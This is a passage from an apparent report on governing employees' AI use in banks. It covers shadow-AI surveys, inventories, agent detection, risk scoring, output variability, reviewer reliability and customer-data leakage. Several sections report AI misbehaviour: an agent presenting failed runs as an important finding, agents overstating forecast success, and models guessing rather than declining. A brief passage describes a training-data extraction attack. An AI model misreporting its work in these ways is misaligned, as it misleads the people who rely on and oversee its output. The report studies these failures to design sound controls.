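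According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited a higher figure of 71% for UK employees who had used AI tools their employer had not approved, in a blog post on 7 September 2026. The figure comes from Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, for which the polling company Censuswide questioned 2,003 UK employees in October 2025.

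The 71% is the share who had ever used an unapproved consumer tool at work, while 51% still did so every week. Microsoft sells the approved alternative and recommends "enterprise-grade AI" as the solution in its announcement. The sample included at least 100 people in financial services, but Microsoft published no separate result for them. A result from only 100 people could easily be off by nine percentage points in either direction.

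Other surveys give different numbers. A survey by Cybernews, a website about online security, found that 59% of more than 1,000 US employees used unapproved AI, and that the share was 93% among executives and senior managers, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. *Shadow AI triples in a year*, published by the IT services company Nasstar, says that 45% of employees use unapproved tools, but that figure comes from a report by the telecoms company Verizon, where it is the share of employees who regularly use any AI tool, approved or not, on a work device.

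### What the finance surveys measure

The Bank of England and FCA survey of firms is the best source on finance, but firms can report only the AI use they know about, so the survey cannot show how much they have missed. Of the 196 firms that took part, 86% used AI. DIGIT reports that among the 105 that answered the full set of questions, 80% had deployed agents and 94% had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half monitored their AI systems continuously.

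The software suppliers SAS and Microsoft paid for another survey, of 300 bank executives. Noto reports that 99% of the executives' banks used AI in decisions, but only 18% had "operational AI governance". The gap between this 18% and the regulators' figure of 94% probably reflects who was asked, and the difference between having a policy and putting it into operation, more than any difference between British banks and banks elsewhere.

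None of these surveys measures unapproved use among bank staff. The Australian interviews are the nearest substitute, because infrastructure operators are also tightly regulated. Only one of the 27 organisations reported no unapproved use, which it attributed to blocking AI tools early. An interviewee at another organisation estimated that 80% or 90% of people used them, and interviewees said that unapproved use continued after official tools arrived. But these are the impressions of senior staff, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues did not measure use.

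The rate of unapproved use could be lower in banks than in other industries, because banks restrict their computers more than most employers do. It could also be higher, because finance and insurance is one of the sectors where Microsoft found AI use most common. A bank can reasonably assume from this evidence that every large department has some unapproved use, but it can't estimate how much.

### Why declaration works less well than it did for spreadsheets

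Managers at the bank Chambers and Hamill studied failed to declare some spreadsheets because of oversight or confusion. Few managers had much reason to hide one, and colleagues who used the same file could see it on a shared drive.

An employee who declares an unapproved chatbot may be admitting to a breach of policy. The manager often cannot declare it instead, because a report drafted with AI looks like any other report. The list will therefore tend to omit the uses the bank most needs to know about.

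Suppose a department has 40 recurring uses of AI tools, 30 on the approved assistant and 10 on public chatbots. If staff declare 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, the inventory will list 27 approved uses and 3 unapproved ones. It would be three-quarters complete, but it would put unapproved use at 10% of the total when the true share is 25%.

Some staff will also give a wrong answer by mistake. More than half of the AI users in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed, and nearly one employee in five did not know whether their employer had a policy on generative AI. Staff can't reliably answer "do you use any unapproved AI?" unless they know what the bank has approved. It is better to ask which AI tools they used last month and what for.

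The NCSC has argued for some years that firms need openness as well as technical controls. *Spotlight on shadow IT* (Simon B, 2023), a blog post from the agency, recommends a culture in which staff can talk about security problems, including policies that stop them from working effectively. The agency's advice on AI is much the same. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports that the NCSC told organisations to learn what employees need and to aim to reduce unapproved use without expecting to eliminate it.

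In practice this probably means promising not to discipline staff for past uses they declare, at least for a fixed period. A bank still cannot ignore an employee who has put customers' records into a public chatbot. But if declaring a tool leads only to a reprimand and the loss of that tool, very few staff will do it.

A bank can use an anonymous survey to check how complete the declarations are. If 60 people in a department say anonymously that they use AI for client reports and only ten have declared it, the bank learns that at least 50 people have not declared their use, without learning their names. The survey will still undercount, because some people conceal their use even when answering anonymously, as Gillespie and colleagues say of their own results.

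### What technical records can show

A bank can also look for AI tools in records that it already keeps or can collect.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Network records | Which AI services work devices connected to, and when | The task, and devices outside the bank's network |
| Software inventory | AI products installed on the bank's computers | Tools that run in a browser, small scripts, new features in old products |
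| Expense records | AI subscriptions that staff claim back | Free tools |
| Device scan | AI programs installed, set up or running on a work computer | The task, personal devices, agents that run on a supplier's servers |

Network records are most useful for finding public chatbots, which staff reach at known web addresses. They are much less useful for finding embedded AI features, because the traffic may go to a supplier the bank already uses. ISACA also suggests data loss prevention software, which checks for sensitive information leaving the firm. This may reveal some risky uses, but it will miss any that involve no sensitive data.

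Expense records are easy to search, and they can identify employees who rely on a tool enough to pay for it. But most use will not appear in them. In the global survey, only 18% of AI users had paid for a public tool, while 70% used free ones, and many of those who paid may never have claimed it as an expense.

None of these records shows what the work was for. A bank might learn that 40 people in its credit department connected to a chatbot last week, but not that one of them was preparing the committee's table. When a network scan found an unknown spreadsheet, someone could open it and see what it calculated. A connection record doesn't show how the tool was used, so the bank still has to ask the employee. The bank can compile most of its list of products through technical discovery, but it needs staff to describe their work before it can list the uses.

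### An experiment in finding agents

Agents can be harder to find than chatbots because many run as programs on the employee's own computer, and some are scripts of a few dozen lines that no software inventory records. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a scan of the computer could find these agents.

One way to find AI agents is to look for their typical behaviour, which is keeping a connection open to a remote service and running commands on the computer. Software updaters and administrators' automated scripts do this too. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that is not AI, and that no rule based only on the pattern of programs and connections can tell the two apart.

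One detector for Windows also considers identity. It compares what it finds on the computer with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for language-model services, and combines the result with evidence of which AI tools someone has installed, set up or run.

The researchers tested the new detector on a single workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two rules that used behaviour alone flagged every twin as an agent. The detector flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs.

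This supports the argument about identity well, since the behavioural rules failed exactly as the researchers had predicted. It is much weaker evidence of how the detector would perform in a bank. The researchers built the agents themselves, and they say the test is too small to rank detectors. The detector often missed agents that ran only occasionally, and it could not always link a connection to the company behind it. Someone also has to keep the catalogue up to date as new services appear.

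False alarms could be a problem at a large bank. The detector runs every hour, so a bank with 20,000 laptops in use for eight hours a day would run 160,000 scans daily. If one scan in a thousand wrongly reported an agent, staff would face 160 false alarms a day. A test with nine harmless workloads is too small to distinguish that rate from zero.

### Monitoring and privacy

A bank could learn what staff use AI for by recording everything they type into it, but the record would also include personal matters, such as a question about an illness or a complaint about a manager. Privacy and employment laws limit this kind of monitoring to different degrees in different countries. Even where it is legal, it can damage trust, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can happen if employees take it as a sign that managers distrust them. In the global survey, 42% of employees at organisations that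 used AI said it had increased the monitoring of staff.

That would be a practical loss as well as an ethical one, because the list of uses depends on employees being willing to talk. A bank that reads everyone's prompts may get fewer honest declarations, even though it collects more text. It may also lead employees to hide their use of AI tools, though none of these studies measured whether that happens.

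The detector that Canale and Soulis built is a reasonable compromise. It never reads the content of files or conversations and does not block anything. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice and records that the user has acknowledged it, so the employee knows what the employer has seen. The notice could easily link to the form for declaring a use.

A bank could follow the same principle elsewhere by using network records to find departments where AI use is common and then asking people there about their work. As long as the bank has told staff in advance, it can more easily justify keeping full conversations from approved tools used for critical work, because a reviewer may later need to see how someone reached a figure.

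### What carries over from the spreadsheet inventory

A list of recurring AI uses can record the owner, purpose and risk rating of each entry in much the same way as a spreadsheet inventory. It can also keep the yearly check that each entry is still correct. The list of AI products needs checking more often, because suppliers can add AI features at any time.

Banks can also handle the AI tools they find the way they handle user-built spreadsheets. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 systems that staff had set up without approval. After finding these systems, firms phased them out, replaced them, or kept them under the management of IT or the business. AIB Capital Markets sorted its critical spreadsheets in much the same way. A bank that discovers the analyst's use of a public chatbot could end that use, move the work to the approved assistant, or assess the chatbot and approve it.

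A bank cannot expect even a determined search for AI tools to produce a nearly complete list, as it can with spreadsheets. A forgotten spreadsheet stays on the server, where the next scan can find it, but an undeclared conversation on a personal account may leave the bank nothing to find. Infosecurity Magazine reports that David Chismon of the NCSC warned security teams not to assume "they are seeing the full picture", and the warning applies equally to whoever keeps the inventory.

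For critical work, a bank can avoid some of this by starting with the documents it produces. It already knows which regulatory returns, accounts and credit papers these are, and a named person usually signs each one. The bank could require that person to state whether anyone used AI to prepare the document, for which part and with which tool. It could then add the credit committee's table to the inventory even if the analyst had never filled in a form. People could still conceal their use, but they would have to give a false answer about a particular document, which is harder than ignoring a general questionnaire.

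## Ranking AI uses by risk and testing the output

Once a bank has listed a recurring use of AI, it has to decide how strictly to control that use. Wesleyan did this for spreadsheets by scoring complexity and materiality from 1 to 3 each and requiring set steps for design and testing when the total reached 5. The same method can work for AI, but both scores need some adjustment.

### Three uses of one assistant

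In another invented example, a credit analyst uses the bank's approved AI assistant three times in one day. The analyst first asks it to reword an email about moving a meeting. Next, the analyst has it summarise a 60-page credit file for the manager who will decide whether to renew the loan. Finally, the analyst pastes in loan records and asks for the total of overdue loans, as the regulator defines it, for the quarterly return.

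Complexity is the harder score to apply. Wesleyan gave 3 to any file that involved modelling, and a language model is far more complex than any spreadsheet, so all three uses would score 3. But complexity mattered at Wesleyan because, as Turner explains, the more complex an application is, the less likely anyone but its author is to understand it. For an AI assistant, the closest equivalent is how hard the answer is to check. A use could score 1 if the user can judge the result by reading it, 2 if the user has to compare it with a source, and 3 if someone has to redo the work or test the method.

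The materiality score needs a smaller change. Wesleyan gave a materiality score of 3 to any application with private information, which made sense for spreadsheets because restricting access to the file protects both the data and the formulas. With an AI assistant, data security depends on the supplier and the contract, while accuracy depends on checking the output. The materiality score should therefore measure only the harm from a wrong answer, and a separate rule should cover data. Wesleyan also had such a rule. An application that held customer data could never rate lower than green, so a department always had to review it once a year.

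| Use | Difficulty of checking | Materiality | Total | What the use requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword an email | 1 | 1 | 2 | The analyst reads it before sending |
| Summarise a credit file | 2 | 2 | 4 | The analyst compares it with the file |
| Draft a figure for a return | 3 | 3 | 6 | An inventory entry, testing and independent review |

No single rating for the assistant suits all three uses. If the bank rates it 6, the analyst can't use it to move a meeting without test records and a reviewer, and will probably use a personal chatbot instead. If the bank rates it 2, nobody has to check the regulatory return. The average, 4, is below Wesleyan's threshold, so the figure would still go to the regulator untested.

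Wesleyan avoided this problem by rating each spreadsheet rather than Excel itself. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies excludes generative AI, but it similarly states that even a sound conventional model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misuses it.

### When staff cannot register every use

One objection is that people use an assistant too often to register each use. If 1,000 employees each make five requests a day for 220 working days, they make 1.1 million requests a year. At Wesleyan's ten minutes per entry, registering them would take about 183,000 hours, a year's full-time work for more than 100 people.

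A bank can avoid this by approving classes of use once and asking staff only to recognise which class they are in. Three classes would cover most work:

- **Open use:** the output stays within the team or has no effect on a decision, and the user can judge it by reading it. Staff register nothing.
- **Checked use:** the output informs a decision or goes to a customer, and the user can compare it with a source. Staff check every fact against that source and note on the document that they used AI.
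- **Registered use:** the output goes into the accounts or a regulatory return, decides whether a customer gets credit, or is too hard to check against a source. The use has an inventory entry, an owner, test records and an independent reviewer.

Staff should choose the risk class based on where the output will go, which they usually know before they start. A rule based on the type of task, such as "summaries are allowed", works badly because the same summary might go into an analyst's own notes or to a credit committee.

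Uses can also move to a stricter class. The manager who receives the credit summary may at first read the file too, then gradually stop, until the renewal decision depends on the summary alone. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe a similar precaution of monitoring models that a bank considers immaterial for conditions that would make them material. For an assistant, the bank could require a review of the class when someone reuses the output in the same report, sends it to a new recipient, or passes it to a reader who does not have the source.

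As with Wesleyan's self-scored spreadsheets, someone independent needs to check a sample. Here, that person would read a sample of open uses from the assistant's records and count how many belong in a stricter class.

### What a spreadsheet test assumes

A reviewer tests a spreadsheet by entering values with known answers, comparing the results and reading the formulas. If a cell multiplies B2 by C2, the reviewer does not have to try every pair of numbers, because the formula shows how the cell will treat all of them. The department then locks the file. The test remains valid until someone changes the file, which change control is meant to catch.

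A few test cases can cover thousands of later uses of a spreadsheet, as long as the file is stable and its formulas are visible. An AI assistant is not stable in this way, and it has no visible formulas to check.

Microsoft spent about a year testing an Excel function that let users write a formula asking a language model to, for example, sort customer comments into categories. A reviewer could read the request in the cell but could not see how the model produced the answer. *COPILOT Function*, Microsoft's help page, tells users to avoid the function for numerical calculations and financial reporting. It also warns that results may change over time even with the same inputs, and suggests pasting the results as fixed values to prevent this.

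Microsoft announced in August 2026 that it would withdraw Excel's COPILOT function on 14 September (*Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available*, 2026). The function had never reached a full public launch (TechRadar, *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year*), so few critical files should have depended on it. Anyone who had built it into a monthly report had about a month to find another method. Microsoft directed users to the Copilot assistant beside the worksheet, but its *What is Copilot in Excel?* advises against using that assistant for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance.

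### Answers that change from run to run

A language model produces text piece by piece, usually choosing each piece from several likely options with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely option and give the same answer to the same prompt, but in practice the answers often differ.

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested at IBM whether five models gave the same answers when a task was repeated. The three financial tasks were answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing client messages and turning questions into database queries. They ran each combination of model and task 16 times. At temperature zero, two small models, one of them IBM's own, gave identical answers every time, while the largest did so in only 12.5% of runs. A known cause of the variation is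 that suppliers process requests in batches, and batch size can slightly alter the arithmetic. Engineers can remove this effect, but bank staff cannot do so from a chat window.

Consistency also depended on the type of task. At a slightly higher temperature of 0.2, the database queries stayed the same, but only 25% to 75% of the answers about annual reports did.

Two summaries can use different words and still give the same answer, as when one calls a borrower "profitable" and the next says that it "made a profit". Khatchadourian and Franco therefore also counted how often the numbers or the cited sources changed, which is closer to what a bank needs to know. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) describes another useful measure, which is the share of runs that match the most common result when an analysis is run ten times.

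These studies used older or smaller models, but newer models' answers still vary from run to run. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave AI agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might predict them. Each agent had to build a forecasting model and decide whether it would beat a simple historical average. When Liu repeated the task on the same data, two runs reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, and 15% and 20% of the time for two versions of GPT-6.1.

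Numerical forecasts can be much steadier. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) used a language model to make three separate forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance came from differences between the responses and 4% from repeating the request. Measured by standard deviation, forecasts for the same response typically varied about a fifth as much as forecasts across the whole sample.

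The two results are compatible because a small change in an estimate barely matters if the bank uses the number itself, but can reverse a yes-or-no decision when the evidence is close to the threshold. Variation in the assistant's answers is therefore most dangerous when the bank uses it for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a borrower has broken a loan condition.

A user can run an important request three times and compare the answers. This is an easy way to spot unreliable answers, but agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake. On 20 of Liu's samples where nothing predicted returns, all three runs agreed 70% to 85% of the time, yet across all 110 such samples the same agents wrongly reported a successful forecast in 16% to 44% of cases.

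### Models that change without notice

Change control for spreadsheets is designed for changes made inside the bank. The supplier of an AI assistant can replace the model overnight, and staff may see no difference on the screen.

An update that improves a model overall can make it worse at a particular task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares GPT-6.2 Sol with its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol. The new model gained two points on the testing firm's general index but lost 14 points on one of the firm's tests for coding agents, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. The test concerned software, so the result may not hold for credit files. But a bank that looked only at the general index would have no reason to check whether its AI-written summaries had started to leave out facts.

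Liu faced the same problem. The two OpenAI models had undated names, so the models behind those names could have changed during the study. When Liu later tested a new instruction, Liu therefore reran the old one alongside it for comparison. The rerun produced false success rates of 20% and 41%, close to the original 16% and 44%. A bank can similarly keep a set of cases with known answers and rerun them after every announced update, and on a regular schedule in case of unannounced ones.

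A contract for a fixed, dated version is better protection while it lasts, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. An employee using a free public chatbot has no such contract.

An update to an AI assistant can also change all of a bank's uses of it on the same day, whereas the bank's 300 critical spreadsheets will mostly fail separately. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies advise banks to consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data or methods.

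### Reasoning that nobody can inspect

A user can ask an assistant to explain its answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached the answer. Thorne distinguishes such an explanation from a view of the process inside the model, some of which is "unknowable".

Thorne suggests asking the model to attach a confidence figure to each formula it writes, but Liu's results cast doubt on how reliable such figures are. When the three commercial agents concluded that their forecasts would succeed, they put the chance at 59% to 69% on average, but only 35% to 48% of those forecasts succeeded. The stated probabilities also added almost no information beyond the agents' yes-or-no answers. Investment returns are unusually hard to predict, so confidence figures may be more useful for formulas, but a bank should test that before relying on them.

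A better remedy is to ask for something a person can check. For the overdue loans, the analyst could ask the assistant to write a formula and let Excel calculate the total. A reviewer can then see whether the formula counts loans exactly 90 days late and test it on last quarter's records, for which the bank already has an agreed total. The formula also gives the same result every time, even if the model that wrote it changes. It is then an ordinary EUC application, so the existing controls apply.

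Nothing equivalent exists for a summary. The analyst can ask the assistant for a page number beside each statement, which makes the statements quicker to check but doesn't help the analyst notice an important fact that the assistant left out.

### Dependence on wording and context

Rephrasing a question can change the answer. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), researchers repeated identical requests to two small models at temperature zero and found distinct outputs in about 24% and 9% of runs. When they changed the wording, the figures rose to 57% and 27%.

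Liu tested something more serious, which was whether the user's expectations would change the conclusion. Some agents received an extra sentence saying that earlier research had found a real pattern, and others a sentence saying that a pattern was very unlikely. On the same 160 samples, the share of positive conclusions changed as follows:

| Agent | Told a pattern was unlikely | No extra sentence | Told a pattern existed |
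|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Some of Terra's forecasts benefited from a flaw in the simulated data, but a gap of 42 percentage points remained after Liu's most cautious correction for it. A loan officer who begins with "this looks like a strong borrower" may well get a more favourable summary than a colleague who does not.

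For recurring work, a bank can reduce this with a set prompt that staff may not edit, but it has to test the wording for missed findings as well as false ones. Liu added a sentence telling the agents to report success only if the evidence met a conventional statistical standard. False successes almost disappeared, falling from 20% to zero for GPT-6.1 Sol. But Sol's detection rate for real patterns also fell, from 59% to 6%. A bank that rewrote a prompt to stop false alarms about borrowers, and then counted only false alarms, could fail to notice that the tool was missing more real problems.

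A set prompt also does not control the rest of the context. The documents differ every time. Earlier messages in the same conversation can influence the answer too, so staff should start a new conversation for each case.

The four common remedies each help with different problems:

| Problem | Fixed version | Log | Set prompt | Checkable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying answers | Helps little | Shows which answer staff received | Helps little | Ends it once the code exists |
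| Vendor updates | Prevents them for a time | Can show which version answered | No help | Protects existing code |
| Hidden reasoning | No help | No help | Can require sources | Makes the method readable |
| Wording and context | No help | Shows what staff asked | Fixes the wording but not the context | Limits it to writing the code |

Without a log, a reviewer may be unable to establish what happened, although logging does not prevent errors. Khatchadourian and Franco recorded the full request and response, the time, the model's settings and the version of each source document. The version matters because someone may have edited the document by the time an auditor asks about it.

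### What 60 clean tests prove

Suppose the bank tests its credit summaries on 60 different files, and a reviewer finds no serious error in any of them. If each summary has the same chance *p* of a serious error, independently of the others, the chance of 60 clean results is (1 − *p*)^60. The largest *p* that still gives a clean test at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05

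which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. At 95% confidence, then, the bank can rule out failure rates above 4.9% but none below it. An analyst who summarised 20 files a week at that rate would produce about one seriously wrong summary every week.

One failure in the 60 tests would raise the limit to about 7.7%. To lower the limit to 1%, the bank would need 299 tests without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives nearly the same limit and is easier to remember. The perfect scores in IBM's experiment came from 16 runs per condition, so the true share of differing answers could have been as high as 17%.

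The 60 files must also resemble the work the bank will do. Summarizing one file 60 times would show how much the answer varies but reveal very little about other borrowers. If the bank tests only small companies with tidy accounts, the result does not cover a property group with 40 subsidiaries.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every serious error. In the spreadsheet experiments, people found about 60% of planted mistakes. If reviewers find the same share here, 60 apparently clean summaries are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 8.1% (4.9% divided by 0.6).

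A vendor update voids the test result, because *p* applied only to the old model. The new model may be better or worse, and the earlier tests cannot show which. The bank can reuse the 60 files and the notes on what a good summary of each must contain, but someone has to read 60 new summaries. At half an hour each, that takes 30 hours per update for one use. A computer can check a number against a known answer almost instantly, which is another reason to prefer uses that produce numbers or code.

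### How reliable assistants are now

Published tests give a rough idea of where models fail, but they cannot replace a bank's own tests. Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know the answer to a factual question. In November 2026, at their highest effort settings, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55%.

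These figures measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't answer correctly, so 59% is not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, a model with a rate of 59% answers 24 wrongly and declines 16, so about 29% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model with a rate of 10% answers four wrongly and declines 36, so about 6% of its answers are wrong. The second model is much safer for a bank, although both answer the same number of questions correctly. The questions test general knowledge, and an assistant that works from a credit file should need to guess less often.

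Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. However, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the work on every task would have been refused or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

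In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including newer versions of the two earlier leaders, also fell short of the employee standard. But the models had improved on simpler work. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

AI models' scores on financial tasks depend heavily on how hard the test is. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scored 75.5% on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take a professional several hours. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) used harder problems from finance and ten other fields, and the best model scored 12%. Neither score measures how often an assistant would get a bank's regulatory return wrong.

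Liu's experiment is more useful in one respect, because it compares the agents with an established method on the same data. In samples with no real pattern, a conventional statistical test wrongly reported a pattern 8% of the time, while the three commercial agents did so 16% to 44% of the time. When Liu made the test as permissive as the agents, none of them was clearly better than the test at finding real patterns. An assistant's judgement is therefore a poor substitute for a sound statistical method that a bank already has.

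The remaining errors are also changing. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the weaknesses of the newest models are no longer mainly simple mistakes or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. They are probably also harder for a reviewer to spot. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit set so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who read only the conclusion would have seen a clear and plausible result.

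### Whether people catch the mistakes

Every class of use except the lowest relies on a person to find errors, so the scheme's value depends on how well people do it. The best-known experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), involved 758 staff of the Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on a business case that the researchers designed so that GPT-4, then a leading model, would tend to get it wrong. They had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to back. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those who used it.

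The participants were well educated and knew this kind of work, yet many accepted a wrong answer they could have avoided on their own. The experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers chose a case where the model would fail. Newer models would fail on fewer such cases, but their convincing wrong answers may be just as hard to reject.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) examined when people check AI output. It surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of that use. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The study relied on self-reports and did not measure whether anyone caught an error. Some of the confidence in the AI may also have been justified,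 since simple tasks such as rewording an email need little scrutiny.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, mostly at Microsoft, argues that this matters more than invented facts. In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) expect suppliers to reduce factual errors, but think that people will readily accept any output without an obvious flaw. For example, a summary may contain no false statement and still emphasise the wrong things. The researchers built a prototype that adds short criticisms of the AI's suggestions to a spreadsheet, to make the user think again, but they do not test whether it leads to better decisions.

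The forecast about factual errors was only partly right, because some leading models still guess more than half the time when they lack the answer. But the main argument fits the spreadsheet evidence, in which reviewers were worse at finding subtle mistakes than obvious ones.

Thorne argues that only someone who knows the subject can tell whether a model's output is sensible, because the output sounds just as authoritative when it is wrong. A bank should have credit summaries checked by people who could have written them, and should be wary of giving this work to its most junior staff. Using a second AI model as the only reviewer is unsafe, since it may miss the same things as the first.

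A bank can also test its reviewers directly by planting, say, ten known errors, including some omissions, in a set of AI summaries and counting how many the reviewers report. If they find four, the bank knows that its "checked" class is much less reliable than the name implies.

### The cost of checking

Checking uses up some of the time that AI saves, and for some tasks all of it. Khatchadourian and Franco quote a commentator who thinks that people spend as much time verifying AI's work as they save by using it, but this is an opinion and not a measurement. The balance probably differs from one use to the next. With invented but plausible times for the analyst's three tasks, in minutes:

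| Use | Without AI | Using the assistant | Checking | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword an email | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Summarise a credit file | 90 | 5 | 45 | 40 |
| Figure for a return, as a bare answer | 60 | 5 | 60 | −5 |
| Figure for a return, as a formula | 60 | 10 | 35 | 15 |

An answer without the formula saves no time because the only way to check it is to redo the calculation. The formula takes less time to check, and the department can save more time by reusing it next quarter.

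The check on the credit summary is the most tempting one to skip, because skipping it would raise the time saved from 40 minutes to 85. If the analyst's time costs £60 an hour, the 45-minute check costs £45. Suppose that 5% of summaries contain a serious error and that the check catches 60% of those. It then prevents a serious error in 3% of files, so it pays for itself if such an error costs the bank more than £1,500 on average (£45 divided by 0.03). The check is clearly worth its cost for the renewal of a large business loan, but probably not for notes that the analyst will read once before a phone call.

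## Customer data, bans and approved AI tools

Checking an AI assistant's answer protects a bank against a wrong figure, but it doesn't protect the customer records that an employee pasted in to get the answer. Those records may already be on another company's computers by the time anyone reads the answer.

### How data leaves the bank

An analyst can badly misestimate loan losses in Excel without exposing customer data outside the bank. The data usually leaves only when someone emails the workbook, copies it to another device or publishes it, as in the leaks through hidden rows. A bank can therefore let staff build spreadsheets fairly freely and focus its controls on how the files leave the bank.

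A public chatbot runs on its supplier's computers. When the analyst pastes in a list of customers and presses enter, the browser sends the list to the supplier, which has to hold it at least long enough to answer. Using the tool sends the data, so the bank has no later chance to step in. The analyst may not think of this as sending data, because it feels like typing into a program. The main exception is a model that the bank runs on its own computers, because the list doesn't go to a supplier.

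Staff also tend to send more data than the task needs. Someone who wants a list of 5,000 customers sorted by town may upload the whole file, including birth dates and Social Security numbers. Communications of the ACM cites a survey by the IT services company Telus Digital in which 57% of employees admitted entering sensitive information into public AI assistants, and 68% said they used such assistants through personal accounts.

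### What the supplier may do with it

If the employee uses a personal account, the contract is between the employee and the supplier, and the bank has no rights under it. The terms differ between suppliers and change often. In late 2025, OpenAI could train its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user had switched this off, and it normally removed deleted conversations within 30 days. Anthropic had begun asking users of personal Claude accounts whether it could train on their conversations. If a user agreed, it kept the conversations for up to five years. Otherwise, it normally kept them for 30 days after deletion. Google warned users of its Gemini app not to enter confidential information, because human reviewers might read some of it.

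All three companies promised business customers that they would not train on their data by default. The main differences between the two kinds of account are these:

| Question | Typical personal account | Typical business account |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed the terms? | The employee | The bank |
| Can the supplier train on the data? | Often, unless the user opts out | Not by default |
| Who decides how long the supplier keeps it? | The supplier and the employee | The contract, sometimes with a setting for the bank |
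| Can the bank see what staff entered? | No | Often, if it has bought and set up that feature |
| Must the supplier tell the bank about a breach? | No, since the bank is not its customer | Usually, under the contract |

A court can override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. The order covered personal accounts and some business ones, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from keeping their data. A bank whose staff had used personal accounts could not have stopped OpenAI from keeping those conversations. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

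The risk people mention most is that a model will be trained on customer data and later reveal it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data. For about $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages, some containing real people's contact details. But models memorise text they see many times much more readily than text they see once, so a single customer list is unlikely to be extracted this way.

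Ordinary storage is probably a greater danger than training. Someone may break into the supplier's systems or the employee's account, or the supplier may expose the data by mistake. In March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, which switching off training would not have prevented.

### The upload at Community Bank

Community Bank has branches in southwestern Pennsylvania and West Virginia. Its parent company, CB Financial Services, is listed on Nasdaq, so it has to tell investors about serious security incidents. Most of what is known comes from the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 11 May.

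The bank learned on 5 May that customer information, including names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth, had gone into an unauthorised AI application. It took steps to secure the information and began an investigation with outside security advisers. The incident did not affect operations, payment systems or customers' access to their accounts.

CB nevertheless decided on 7 May that the incident was material, because of "the volume and sensitive nature" of the information. "Material" has a different meaning here than in a risk rating. Under US securities law, roughly, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and that can be true before the company has lost any money. CB had to file within four business days of its decision and did so in two. It said it did not expect a material effect on its financial condition or results.

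The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls this the first filing under the rule for material cybersecurity incidents that was prompted by unauthorised use of an AI tool. CB was also the only company in a collection of 153 filings about cybersecurity incidents to use that rule while expressly ruling out a financial impact, according to Intelligize's *Shadow AI Lands on the SEC's Radar*. Andrew Hoog, who compiled the collection, described the exposed data as "a full identity-theft starter kit".

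Pape (2026) gave a fuller account in June in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, reporting that an employee uploaded the data and that the bank says it contacted the vendor before a model could be trained on the data. Even if so, the vendor had received the records, and the bank had to notify customers. The claim also comes from the bank, which has good reason to reassure them.

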